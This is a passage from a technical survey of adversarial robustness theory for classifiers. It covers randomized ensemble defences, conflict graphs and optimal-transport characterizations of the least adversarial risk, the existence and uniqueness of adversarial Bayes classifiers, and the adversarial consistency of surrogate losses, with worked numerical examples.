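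The theorem concerns an idealized version in continuous time, with a continuous distribution over networks instead of $K$ networks. If the penalty $\beta$ is of order $1/T$ or smaller, the time-averaged strategies after time $T$ form an approximate equilibrium with error of order $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a bounded, continuously differentiable loss, a compact parameter space without a boundary, such as a sphere, and an initial distribution with positive density everywhere in that space.

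The result depends mainly on this last condition. To obtain the rate, Xie and colleagues let the networks' parameters move at a speed of order $1/T^2$, so over a time $T$ they travel a distance of order $1/T$ at most. The theorem therefore describes a defender who starts with every possible network and finds the equilibrium almost entirely by reweighting them. An actual run starts with two to four networks and relies on gradient training to improve them. The error bound also grows with the number of parameters, so for a network with millions of parameters the bound is informative only after an extremely long time.

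Xie and colleagues compared FRAT with the heuristic of Meunier and colleagues and with an earlier method by Pinot and colleagues, which adds a second network trained on attacks against the first. The table gives accuracy under a combination of two strong gradient attacks.

| Method | Networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 45.0% | 22.5% |
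| Meunier and colleagues | 2 | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT | 2 | 48.5% | 23.9% |
| FRAT | 4 | 49.4% | 25.5% |

This comparison did not reproduce the one-point gain that Meunier and colleagues had reported on CIFAR-10, although their method gained up to a point on CIFAR-100. FRAT with four networks gained about two points on each dataset, and a training step on CIFAR-10 took about 4.4 times as long as for a single network. The method of Pinot and colleagues did best on CIFAR-10, with 53.3% accuracy, against an attack that used cross-entropy, the loss it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% against an attack that used a different loss.

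On a two-dimensional problem, Xie and colleagues found that methods that only reweighted 20 random linear classifiers did much worse than standard adversarial training of a single one. The choice of classifiers thus mattered more than their weights, and the equilibrium theorems for a fixed pool do not cover that choice.

More recent work also uses randomized classifiers, but not always to compute an equilibrium. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train many small models on different subsets of the input features and draw a random group of them for each query. Their attacker sees only the predicted labels. They measure success by the number of queries the attacker needs, and report improvements on synthetic data. However, a defence can require more queries without lowering its adversarial risk, because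 the attacker in the equilibrium game already knows the mixture without querying it.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a related problem, in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision. It gives sufficient conditions for the best randomized classifier to outperform the best deterministic one, and shows that fitting the randomized classifier takes about as much data as ordinary learning of a deterministic one. It also notes that regulation may limit random decisions in some settings.

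## Optimal transport and the equilibrium in two-class problems

The algorithms above search for a good mixture over a limited set of classifiers. As noted earlier, mixing is unnecessary in Euclidean space if there are only two classes and the defender may use any classifier. The value of the game then depends only on how much of one class the attacker can pair with points of the other class at most $2\varepsilon$ away. The argument is simplest when the data consist of finitely many points.

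### The conflict graph

Two points of different classes conflict if the same perturbed input could have come from either. In Euclidean space this happens exactly when they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the attacker can then move both to their midpoint. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) represents the data as a conflict graph, with a vertex for each data point and an edge for each conflict. Points of the same class never conflict, because the same label is correct for both. With two classes the graph is therefore bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a point of one class to a point of the other.

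Take four points on a line, with $\varepsilon=1$:

| Point | Position | Class | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | $+1$ | 0.3 |
| $b$ | 2 | $-1$ | 0.1 |
| $c$ | 4 | $+1$ | 0.2 |
| $d$ | 6 | $-1$ | 0.4 |

Each point is exactly 2 away from its neighbours, so the edges are $a$–$b$, $b$–$c$ and $c$–$d$.

The attacker tries to merge mass along the edges. Suppose they move mass $f$ from each of two conflicting points to the same place. Every classifier, deterministic or probabilistic, then errs on exactly $f$ of this mass, as happened when all the data sat at 0 in the three-point example. Its error is therefore at least the sum of $f$ over all merged pairs. The attacker maximizes this sum by solving a maximum-flow problem. Flow runs from a source to the $+1$ points, along the conflict edges to the $-1$ points, and then to a sink. Each link from the source or to the sink has capacity equal to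 the mass of the point it connects, and the conflict edges have unlimited capacity.

In the example, an attacker who first merges $b$ with $c$ uses up all of $b$ and half of $c$, and can then merge only the rest of $c$ with $d$, for a total of 0.2. The attacker does better by merging $b$ with $a$ and $c$ with $d$, for a total of 0.3.

A classifier gives up a point if some attack on that point causes an error. It cannot be safe on both ends of an edge, so the points it gives up form a vertex cover, which is a set containing at least one end of every edge. Conversely, any vertex cover yields a classifier that answers $+1$ within $\varepsilon$ of each $+1$ point not in the cover and $-1$ everywhere else. The attacker cannot move any remaining $-1$ point into the $+1$ region, so this classifier errs only on the cover. The lowest adversarial risk of any deterministic classifier is thus the smallest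 total mass of a vertex cover.

In the example, $b$ and $c$ form a cover of mass 0.3. A matching classifier outputs $+1$ at or below 1 and $-1$ above it. It always misclassifies $c$, but it misclassifies $b$ only under attack, so its clean risk is 0.2 and its adversarial risk is 0.3.

By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest capacity that one must remove to separate the source from the sink, so the attacker's total equals the defender's. Conflict edges have unlimited capacity, so a smallest cut contains only links at the source and the sink. Such links separate the two exactly when the corresponding points form a vertex cover. The most that the attacker can merge therefore equals the least that the defender must give up, and the two strategies form a pure equilibrium. When all points have the same mass, this reduces to the König–Egerváry theorem about matchings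 in bipartite graphs, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) note in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

The flow also specifies a randomized attack. The attacker moves point $u$ to its meeting place with point $v$ with probability $f_{uv}/p_u$, where $f_{uv}$ is the flow between $u$ and $v$ and $p_u$ is the mass of $u$. Here $a$ moves to 1 a third of the time, $d$ moves to 5 half of the time, and $b$ and $c$ always move. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) obtain the attacker's strategy in a similar way in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, using a linear programme that allows any number of classes.

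In the earlier three-point example, the class $-1$ mass at 0 conflicts with both $+1$ points. Along each edge, the attacker merges a quarter of the data's mass from one class with a quarter from the other, for a total of 1/2 from each class. There are two smallest covers, each of mass 1/2. One gives up the two $+1$ points, which leads to the classifier that always predicts $-1$, and the other gives up the point at 0, which leads to the classifier that always predicts $+1$. The mass of 1/2 agrees with the value found earlier for the enlarged game.

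### Turning a probabilistic classifier into a deterministic one

Merged mass causes the same error for probabilistic classifiers, so they cannot do better than the best vertex cover. Let $q_v$ be the probability that such a classifier answers correctly on point $v$ under the worst attack. If $u$ and $v$ conflict, then $q_u+q_v\le 1$, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1 at the input they share. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) prove that these constraints, together with $0\le q_v\le 1$, describe exactly what probabilistic classifiers can achieve.

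We draw a number $t$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and keep the $+1$ points with $q_u>t$ and the $-1$ points with $q_v>1-t$. Two conflicting points cannot both be kept, since $q_u+q_v$ would then exceed 1, so some deterministic classifier is safe on all the points kept. Each point $v$ is kept with probability $q_v$. The average mass kept therefore equals the probabilistic classifier's accuracy under attack, and at least one value of $t$ keeps at least that much. The construction needs two sides with opposite thresholds, so it fails when three classes produce an odd cycle of conflicts.

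It also depends on the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy replaces the error with $-\sum_v p_v\log q_v$ under the same constraints, so the loss is infinite if any point is never classified correctly. If two conflicting points have masses 0.7 and 0.3, the defender minimizes the 0-1 loss by giving up the lighter one, but minimizes cross-entropy by classifying the heavier point correctly with probability 0.7 and the lighter one with probability 0.3.

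### From flows to optimal transport

For general distributions, a coupling takes the place of the flow. In the proof of Meunier and colleagues, a coupling paired each input with its altered version. Here it pairs the two classes with each other. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of the inputs in the two classes, and suppose for now that the classes are equally likely. Given a cost $c(x,x')$ for pairing $x$ with $x'$, the optimal transport cost is the least expected cost over all couplings $\pi$ of $p_+$ and $p_-$. Let the cost be 0 if the attacker can merge the two points and 1 otherwise. The optimal transport cost is then the smallest possible probability of a pair that the attacker cannot merge:

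$$D_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)=\inf_{\pi}\;\pi\{(x,x'): d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\}.$$

When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set.

Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that the same number is the solution of a problem about sets. Write $B^{r}$ for the set of points within distance $r$ of $B$. Then

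$$D_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)=\sup_{B}\;\big[p_+(B)-p_-(B^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

Suppose that $B$ contains 60% of class $+1$ but that only 20% of class $-1$ lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $B$. Then every coupling must pair at least 40% of class $+1$ with points that are too far away. The same argument applies to any $B$, so the supremum never exceeds the transport cost. By Strassen's theorem, the two are equal. This theorem is the analogue of max-flow min-cut for general distributions and a special case of Kantorovich duality, the general duality theorem of optimal transport.

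In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues proved that, for equally likely classes,

$$\text{least adversarial risk}=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)\big).$$

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a shorter proof based on Strassen's theorem. The argument has the same two halves as the one for finite data.

For the lower bound, the attacker takes an optimal coupling of the two classes. If the two points in a pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker moves both to their midpoint. This merges a fraction $1-D_\varepsilon$ of each class with the other, so every classifier errs on half of the merged data.

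For the upper bound, the defender picks a set $B$ that comes close to the supremum and answers $+1$ within $\varepsilon$ of $B$ and $-1$ elsewhere. No attack can cause an error on a $+1$ point in $B$, or on a $-1$ point more than $2\varepsilon$ from $B$. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p_+(B))+p_-(B^{2\varepsilon})\big]=\tfrac12\big(1-[p_+(B)-p_-(B^{2\varepsilon})]\big),$$

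which is as close as desired to $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$. In the four-point example, each class has mass 1/2 and the attacker merges 0.3 of it. The unmerged share of each class is $D_\varepsilon=0.4$, and the formula gives $\tfrac12(1-0.4)=0.3$, as before.

The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues also covers attackers whose allowed changes are not defined by a distance. The transport cost between two points is 0 if the attacker can turn both into the same input and 1 otherwise. The proof starts from the pairs with cost 1 in an optimal coupling and follows chains of conflicts outward from them, much as a flow algorithm looks for a way to reroute flow.

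The formula also gives the attack budget at which no classifier does better than guessing. Pydi and Jog show that $D_\varepsilon=0$ exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two classes is at most $2\varepsilon$. The attacker can then make the two class distributions identical.

### Two Gaussian classes

Let classes $-1$ and $+1$ have the normal distributions $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, with equal priors, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. Without an attacker, the best rule predicts the sign of $x$ and errs with probability $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Under attack, the same rule errs on every $-1$ point above $-0.5$ and every $+1$ point below $0.5$, so its adversarial risk is $\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.309$.

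No classifier has a lower adversarial risk than the sign rule. The attacker can shift all of class $-1$ right by 0.5 and all of class $+1$ left by 0.5, which turns the classes into $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$. The lowest error any classifier can achieve on these two distributions is also $\Phi(-0.5)$, so the sign rule and the shift form a pure equilibrium.

In terms of transport, $D_\varepsilon=1-2\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.383$. An optimal coupling pairs points of class $-1$ with points of class $+1$ exactly 1 to their right, as far as the two densities allow, and pairs the rest arbitrarily. The coupling that moves every point by 2 minimizes the average squared distance but doesn't help this attacker, because every pair is too far apart to merge. Bounds based on ordinary Wasserstein distances are weak for a similar reason. Pydi and Jog derive the lower bound $\tfrac12[1-(W_p/2\varepsilon)^p]$, where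 $W_p$ is the $p$-Wasserstein distance between the classes. Here $W_p=2$ and $2\varepsilon=1$, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

At $\varepsilon=1$ the shift makes the two classes identical, and the minimum adversarial risk reaches 1/2. For larger $\varepsilon$, the sign rule has an adversarial risk of $\Phi(\varepsilon-1)$, which is above 1/2, so the defender does better by giving every input the same label.

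The sign rule is optimal for every budget below 1, but this depends on the two classes having the same spread. Suppose instead that both classes are centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for class $-1$ and 2 for class $+1$. According to Pydi and Jog, the best classifier answers $+1$ when $|x|\ge m$, where $m$ is the point at which the wide density at $m+\varepsilon$ equals the narrow density at $m-\varepsilon$. Without an attacker, $m\approx1.36$ and the risk is 0.339. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the defender raises $m$ to about 2.35, which protects the narrow class but misclassifies much more of the wide one, and the risk rises to 0.455.

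In higher dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues consider Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix. A linear classifier is optimal, and an optimal attack again shifts each class by a fixed vector towards the other. Their 2021 paper shows that the same shift is optimal for cross-entropy loss. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to $\varepsilon$, this shift is the attack in Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, which moves each feature's mean towards zero and stops if it reaches zero. For Gaussian data, this attack is optimal even when the defender may use any classifier.

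For example, suppose $\varepsilon=0.5$ and, for class $+1$, one feature has mean 1 and 25 others have mean 0.2. The best classifier for clean data uses all 26 features and errs on 8% of clean inputs and 76% of attacked ones. The attacker can erase the 25 weak features, so the best classifier under attack uses only the strong one. It errs on 16% of clean inputs and 31% of attacked ones. The defender avoids this trade-off if the attacker's limits have the same shape as the data's covariance, because one classifier is then optimal for every $\varepsilon$.

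*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which derives similar transport formulae, recommends normal training on adversarially augmented data instead of adversarial training on normal data. The three-point example showed that this can fail even when the attack is optimal. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, it works for the shift because the sign rule is the only best response to the shifted classes. But another optimal attack moves only the mass that it merges. Every threshold from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ has an error of 0.309 on the data altered by this attack, but a threshold at 0.5 has an adversarial risk of 0.329. The recommendation is therefore safe only for attacks to which every best response is also robust.

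### Unequal priors and the least favourable pair

When one class is rarer than the other, the attacker cannot merge all of the common class and must choose which part of it to use. Suppose that class $+1$ has prior probability $s\le\tfrac12$, and let $T=(1-s)/s$ be the ratio of the priors. In their later paper, Pydi and Jog give the formula

$$\text{least adversarial risk}=s\Big(1-\inf_{q\,\le\,T p_-}D_\varepsilon(q,p_+)\Big),$$

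where $q$ ranges over the probability distributions that satisfy $q(B)\le T\,p_-(B)$ for every set $B$. The right-hand side is the largest mass of class $+1$ that the attacker can pair with an equal mass of class $-1$ at most $2\varepsilon$ away, just as in the flow problem. If the four points $a$ to $d$ instead have masses 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, then $s=0.4$ and the largest flow is 0.3. The attacker can pair three quarters of class $+1$, so the infimum is 0.25.

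The proof extends Strassen's theorem to distributions with unequal total mass. Pydi and Jog first prove the extension for finitely many points with linear programming duality, then use approximation to reach the general case.

The same paper describes the value of the game from the attacker's side. The Bayes error of two class distributions is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on them. For equal priors it is $\tfrac12(1-D_0)$, where $D_0$ is the total variation distance. Pydi and Jog prove that

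$$D_\varepsilon(p_+,p_-)=\min_{p_+',\,p_-'}D_0(p_+',p_-'),$$

where $p_+'$ and $p_-'$ range over the ∞-Wasserstein balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around $p_+$ and $p_-$. These are the distributions that the attacker can reach. The left-hand side determines the min-max value, and the right-hand side determines the max-min value, because an attacker who commits first wants the two classes to be as hard to distinguish as possible. The two values are therefore equal. The value of the game is the largest Bayes error that the attacker can create, although the paper's abstract calls it the minimum Bayes error. The equality of the two values also holds for unequal priors.

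A pair of distributions that attains this maximum is a least favourable pair, the counterpart of Wald's least favourable prior. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with equal spreads, this pair is $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$.

### Midpoints and optimal strategies

The attacker can merge two points at their midpoint only if the midpoint is a possible input. A metric space has the midpoint property if every two points have a third point at half their distance from both. Every normed vector space has this property, but a space of only two points at distance 1 does not. If each class contains one of these points and $\varepsilon=0.6$, the points are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the formula gives a risk of 1/2. But the attacker cannot move either point, so a classifier can label both correctly.

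Pydi and Jog assume that midpoints exist in their minimax theorems for general spaces. They state the formula for unequal priors without this assumption, but the two-point space is a counterexample, so the formula needs the assumption too. The 2019 theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues does not need it, because its cost depends on whether some input is reachable from both points.

The attacker needs only an input within $\varepsilon$ of both points, which need not be their exact midpoint. In digital images, for example, pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 10 and 11 have no valid midpoint. But if the budget $\varepsilon$ is a whole number, any two values at most $2\varepsilon$ apart have a whole number within $\varepsilon$ of both. The formula therefore holds for such images with a budget of 8 levels per pixel.

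What the theorems of Pydi and Jog guarantee about optimal strategies depends on the space and the priors:

| Space | Priors | Optimal attack | Optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Any complete separable space with midpoints | Equal | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Any complete separable space with midpoints | Unequal | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Only the first row guarantees an exact pure equilibrium; the other two guarantee approximate ones. For equal priors, the attacker's optimum exists because some coupling always attains the transport cost. The defender's optimum exists only if some set $B$ attains the supremum in Strassen's theorem. Bhagoji and colleagues state that an optimal classifier also exists in general spaces, but their proof does not check that the sets it constructs are measurable.

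### Robust tests from 1973

Fan's theorem, which Meunier and colleagues used for mixtures, does not apply when the defender must choose a single decision region, because the average of two regions is not a region. For Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog instead use a theory from robust statistics that Peter Huber and Volker Strassen developed in 1973. It deals with a statistician who must decide between two hypotheses but knows the distribution under each only approximately, so each hypothesis corresponds to a set of possible distributions.

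For one of these sets, let $v(A)$ be the highest probability that any of its members gives to the event $A$. Huber and Strassen's main condition is that $v$ be 2-alternating, meaning that for all events $A$ and $B$

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

If both sets satisfy this condition and some continuity requirements, they contain a least favourable pair, and an optimal test between the two members of the pair is also a minimax test between the two sets.

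Robust statistics usually deals with faulty data and imperfect models. A total variation neighbourhood, for instance, allows a small share of the data to be anything at all. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can instead alter all of the data, but only slightly. Pydi and Jog prove that the condition holds for this attacker too. The highest probability that the attacker can give to $A$ is $\mu(A^\varepsilon)$, the original mass within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. A point is within $\varepsilon$ of $A\cup B$ exactly when it is within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ or of $B$, and a point within $\varepsilon$ of $A\cap B$ is within $\varepsilon$ of both. Hence

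$$\mu\big((A\cup B)^\varepsilon\big)+\mu\big((A\cap B)^\varepsilon\big)\le\mu(A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon)+\mu(A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon)=\mu(A^\varepsilon)+\mu(B^\varepsilon).$$

Huber and Strassen's theorem also gives a single pair that is least favourable for all priors, whereas the transport problem above changes with the ratio $T$. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with equal spreads, the full shift of 0.5 is the worst attack on every rule that predicts $+1$ above some threshold, and the best classifier for the shifted classes is always such a rule. If class $-1$ has prior probability 0.8, the optimal threshold moves from 0 to about 1.39 and the value of the game falls to 0.186, but the attacker's optimal strategy stays the same.

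## Whether an optimal classifier exists, is unique and can be reached by training

Pydi and Jog prove that an optimal decision region (the set of inputs labelled $+1$) exists in Euclidean space. Existence needs proof because the adversarial risk of a region may be undefined, and a sequence of ever better regions may have no limit. Training may still fail to find an optimal region because it minimizes a surrogate loss. A classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk and still have twice the lowest adversarial risk.

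### When the adversarial risk is undefined

Let $A$ be a decision region, $A^c$ its complement, and $A^\varepsilon$ the set of points from which the attacker can reach $A$. Write $P_+(B)$ and $P_-(B)$ for the shares of all the data that lie in a set $B$ and have the labels $+1$ and $-1$. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_-(A^\varepsilon)+P_+\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

The formula needs a probability for each of the two expanded sets. Distributions on Euclidean space normally assign probabilities to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. But $A^\varepsilon$ is usually an uncountable union of closed balls, one around each point of $A$. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) cites a result of Pydi and Jog that, for every positive budget and in every dimension above 1,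 some Borel set has an expansion that is not Borel.

One remedy is to require every move of the attacker to be strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$. The expansion of any set is then open, and therefore Borel. For example, if moves of length exactly $\varepsilon$ are allowed, the expansion of $A=(0,1]$ on the line is $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$, which excludes $-\varepsilon$ because 0 is not in $A$. With strictly shorter moves, it is $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, adopt this version for its simplicity. However, an open ball of radius zero is empty, so the definition does not reduce to the clean risk at $\varepsilon=0$.

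The other remedy keeps the closed balls and enlarges the collection of measurable sets. The universal σ-algebra contains every set that is measurable under the completion of every finite Borel measure. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that if $A$ belongs to this collection, so does $A^\varepsilon$. Proofs can then expand and shrink a region repeatedly without leaving the collection, whereas expanding a Borel set even once may produce a set that is not Borel. Pydi and Jog show that expanding a Lebesgue measurable set in Euclidean space also gives a Lebesgue measurable set. Meunier and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.

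### Finding a limit for a sequence of regions

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of the label $+1$ at $x$. Without an attacker, it is optimal to predict $+1$ exactly when $\eta(x)>1/2$. With an attacker, the loss at $x$ depends on the predictions throughout the ball around $x$, so we cannot choose the prediction at each point separately. Existence proofs usually take a sequence of classifiers, each represented by the region where it predicts $+1$, whose risks approach the infimum, and show that some limit of the sequence attains it.

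A sequence of regions need not converge to a region. Suppose that both labels are equally likely at every point of $[0,1]$. Every region then has clean risk 1/2, including one made of alternating stripes of width $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the striped regions do not converge to a region, but on average they approach a probabilistic classifier that outputs $+1$ half of the time.

The attacker makes the problem easier, because an expansion is a union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ and cannot contain such fine stripes. The boundary of such a union has zero volume. Awasthi and colleagues use this to show that every sequence of regions has a subsequence $A_n$ whose expansions $A_n^\varepsilon$ converge outside a set of zero volume, even if the regions themselves do not. Let $A$ be the set of points that belong to infinitely many of the $A_n$. An attacker who can reach $A$ from a given point can reach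 infinitely many of the $A_n$ from it, and one who can reach $A^c$ can reach $A_n^c$ for all large $n$. Together with the convergence of the expansions, this implies that the risk of $A$ is no higher than the limit of the risks of the $A_n$, so $A$ is optimal.

The theorem assumes that at least one class has a density, so that the exceptional set of zero volume contains none of that class's mass. The version published at NeurIPS in 2021 omitted this assumption. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, the existence theorem of Pydi and Jog assumes that both classes have densities. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) restates a later theorem by Frank and Niles-Weed that needs no densities.

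Awasthi and colleagues also show that some optimal region is a union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$. For example, let $\varepsilon=1$ and $A=[0,5]\cup[7,8]$. A $+1$ point is safe only if everything within distance 1 of it lies in $A$, and $[7,8]$ is too short to contain such a point. Deleting $[7,8]$ therefore doesn't make any $+1$ point less safe. It also protects the $-1$ points between 6 and 9, which the attacker could otherwise move into $[7,8]$.

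### Adversarial risk as a perimeter

Leon Bungert, Nicolás García Trillos and Ryan Murray found another route to existence. As Morris and Murray describe it, they split the adversarial risk into the clean risk and a penalty on the boundary of the region:

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_-(A)+P_+(A^c)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=P_-(A^\varepsilon\setminus A)+P_+\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\setminus A^c\big).$$

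The penalty is the mass of the points that the classifier gets right on clean data but wrong under attack. All of them lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. In the earlier example with classes $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the sign rule has clean risk 0.159 and adversarial risk 0.309, so the penalty is 0.150 and $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon=0.30$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ approaches 0.242, the density of the data at the boundary point 0. In higher dimensions, the limit is the ordinary perimeter weighted by the density of the data.

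This form still makes sense if a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1 replaces the region, where $u(x)$ is the probability of answering $+1$. The risk is convex in $u$, and it equals the average risk of the regions $\{u>t\}$ over thresholds $t$ between 0 and 1. At least one of these regions therefore has risk no higher than that of $u$, as in the conflict graph. This also resolves the difficulty with stripes, because their limit is such a function and a threshold turns it back into a region. Bungert and colleagues use open balls, so measurability is not a concern.

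If several classifiers share the lowest clean risk, then under regularity conditions, optimal robust classifiers approach one with the smallest weighted perimeter as the budget shrinks, by an earlier theorem that Morris and Murray cite. In that theorem, the distance between two classifiers is the volume on which they disagree, so a robust classifier can be close to the limit and still have a small region of wrong answers far from the boundary. Morris and Murray rule out such regions when the clean problem has a unique, sufficiently regular solution, by proving convergence in Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region.

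### A minimax theorem for surrogate losses

In practice, training minimizes a loss $\varphi(yf(x))$, such as the logistic loss $\varphi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The adversarial surrogate risk is

$$R_\varepsilon^\varphi(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(yf(x')\big)\Big].$$

At an input where the label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, a score $s$ has the expected loss $\eta\varphi(s)+(1-\eta)\varphi(-s)$. Write $C^*_\varphi(\eta)$ for the lowest value of this expression over all $s$. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that

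$$\min_f R_\varepsilon^\varphi(f)=\max_{P_+',\,P_-'}\int C^*_\varphi(\eta')\,d(P_+'+P_-'),$$

where $P_+'$ and $P_-'$ range over what the attacker can make of the two classes, and $\eta'$ is the probability of $+1$ at each attacked input. This extends the minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss. The loss $\varphi$ must be non-negative, nonincreasing and lower semicontinuous, and must tend to 0 for large margins. Both optima exist if scores may be infinite.

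The defender uses a single function $f$ and the loss need not be convex, so Sion's theorem does not give this result. Frank and Niles-Weed enlarge the defender's set of choices by replacing $\varphi(f)$ and $\varphi(-f)$ with two separate functions $h_+$ and $h_-$ that satisfy $\eta h_++(1-\eta)h_-\ge C^*_\varphi(\eta)$ for every $\eta$. The enlarged problem is convex, and its minimum equals the attacker's maximum by the Fenchel–Rockafellar duality theorem. They then show that the extra choices do not lower the minimum.

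A function $f^*$ and an attack $(P_+^*,P_-^*)$ are both optimal exactly when they satisfy two conditions, known as complementary slackness:

- the attack attains the worst-case loss of $f^*$ on each class;
- at almost every attacked input, $f^*$ has the score that minimizes the expected loss there.

In the Gaussian example, the optimal attack turns the classes into $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$. The probability of $+1$ at an attacked input $x$ is then $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the score that minimizes the logistic loss is $f^*(x)=x$. Since $f^*$ is increasing, the worst attack shifts class $+1$ as far left as allowed and class $-1$ as far right as allowed, so both conditions hold. Without an attacker, the best score would be $2x$, so robustness halves the score without moving the decision boundary.

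The optimal scores depend on the loss, but Frank and Niles-Weed show that the same attack can be optimal for every loss. They also construct a single function $\hat\eta$, a version of the probability of $+1$ under that attack, from which one can compute an optimal score for any loss. Frank adds that the regions $\{\hat\eta>1/2\}$ and $\{\hat\eta\ge1/2\}$ are both adversarial Bayes classifiers, meaning that no measurable classifier has lower adversarial risk.

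Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a function's surrogate risk is within $\delta$ of the minimum, the optimal attack does cause a loss within $\delta$ of the loss from the worst attack on that function, because every function's loss on the optimally attacked data is at least the minimum risk. As with the 0-1 loss, this guarantees little for a network whose risk is far above the minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing optimal attacks as an open problem.

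### Low surrogate risk with high adversarial risk

A surrogate loss is useful only if lowering it also lowers the error. A loss is consistent if, for every sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the 0-1 risk also approaches its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic and hinge losses do. A loss is adversarially consistent if the same condition holds for the adversarial versions of both risks. Laurent Meunier and others proved in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution.

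Their counterexample uses two equally likely classes, both uniform on the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around 0. The attacker can move every point to 0, so the lowest adversarial risk is 1/2, as in the enlarged three-point example. For a convex loss $\varphi$, any score $s$ at 0 has expected loss $\tfrac12\varphi(s)+\tfrac12\varphi(-s)\ge\varphi(0)$, so the lowest surrogate risk is $\varphi(0)$, and the zero function attains it.

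Let $f_n$ be $-1/n$ at the centre and $1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker moves the $+1$ points to the centre and keeps the $-1$ points away from it. Every point then has loss $\varphi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\varphi(0)$ as $n$ grows. With the logistic loss and $n=100$, the surrogate risk is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693. But every point is misclassified, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$. A continuous function that dips to $-1/n$ in a small neighbourhood of the centre fails in the same way.

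These small scores would do no harm without an attacker, since every classifier errs half the time on such data. But an attacker can use a change of sign to make the defender misclassify both classes, and this change adds very little to a convex loss when the scores are close to zero.

A later theorem by Frank and Niles-Weed, which Frank restates, identifies the losses that avoid this failure. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

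$$\inf_s\tfrac12\big(\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s)\big)<\varphi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, such a loss is lower on average for a definite answer than for a score of zero. One example is the ramp loss $\varphi(m)=\min(1,\max(0,1-m/\rho))$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\rho$. The scores $\rho$ and $-\rho$ both have an expected loss of 1/2, but a score of 0 has a loss of 1. In the ball example, the surrogate risk of $f_n$ is therefore 1, twice the minimum. However, the ramp loss is flat for every negative margin, so misclassified examples contribute nothing to gradient descent updates.

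### Uniqueness decides whether a convex loss works

The criterion concerns all distributions at once, so a convex loss may still be adversarially consistent for a particular one. Frank proves that if the data distribution has a density, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent for that distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that for any two optimal regions $A_1$ and $A_2$, every region that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies inside $A_1\cup A_2$ is also optimal.

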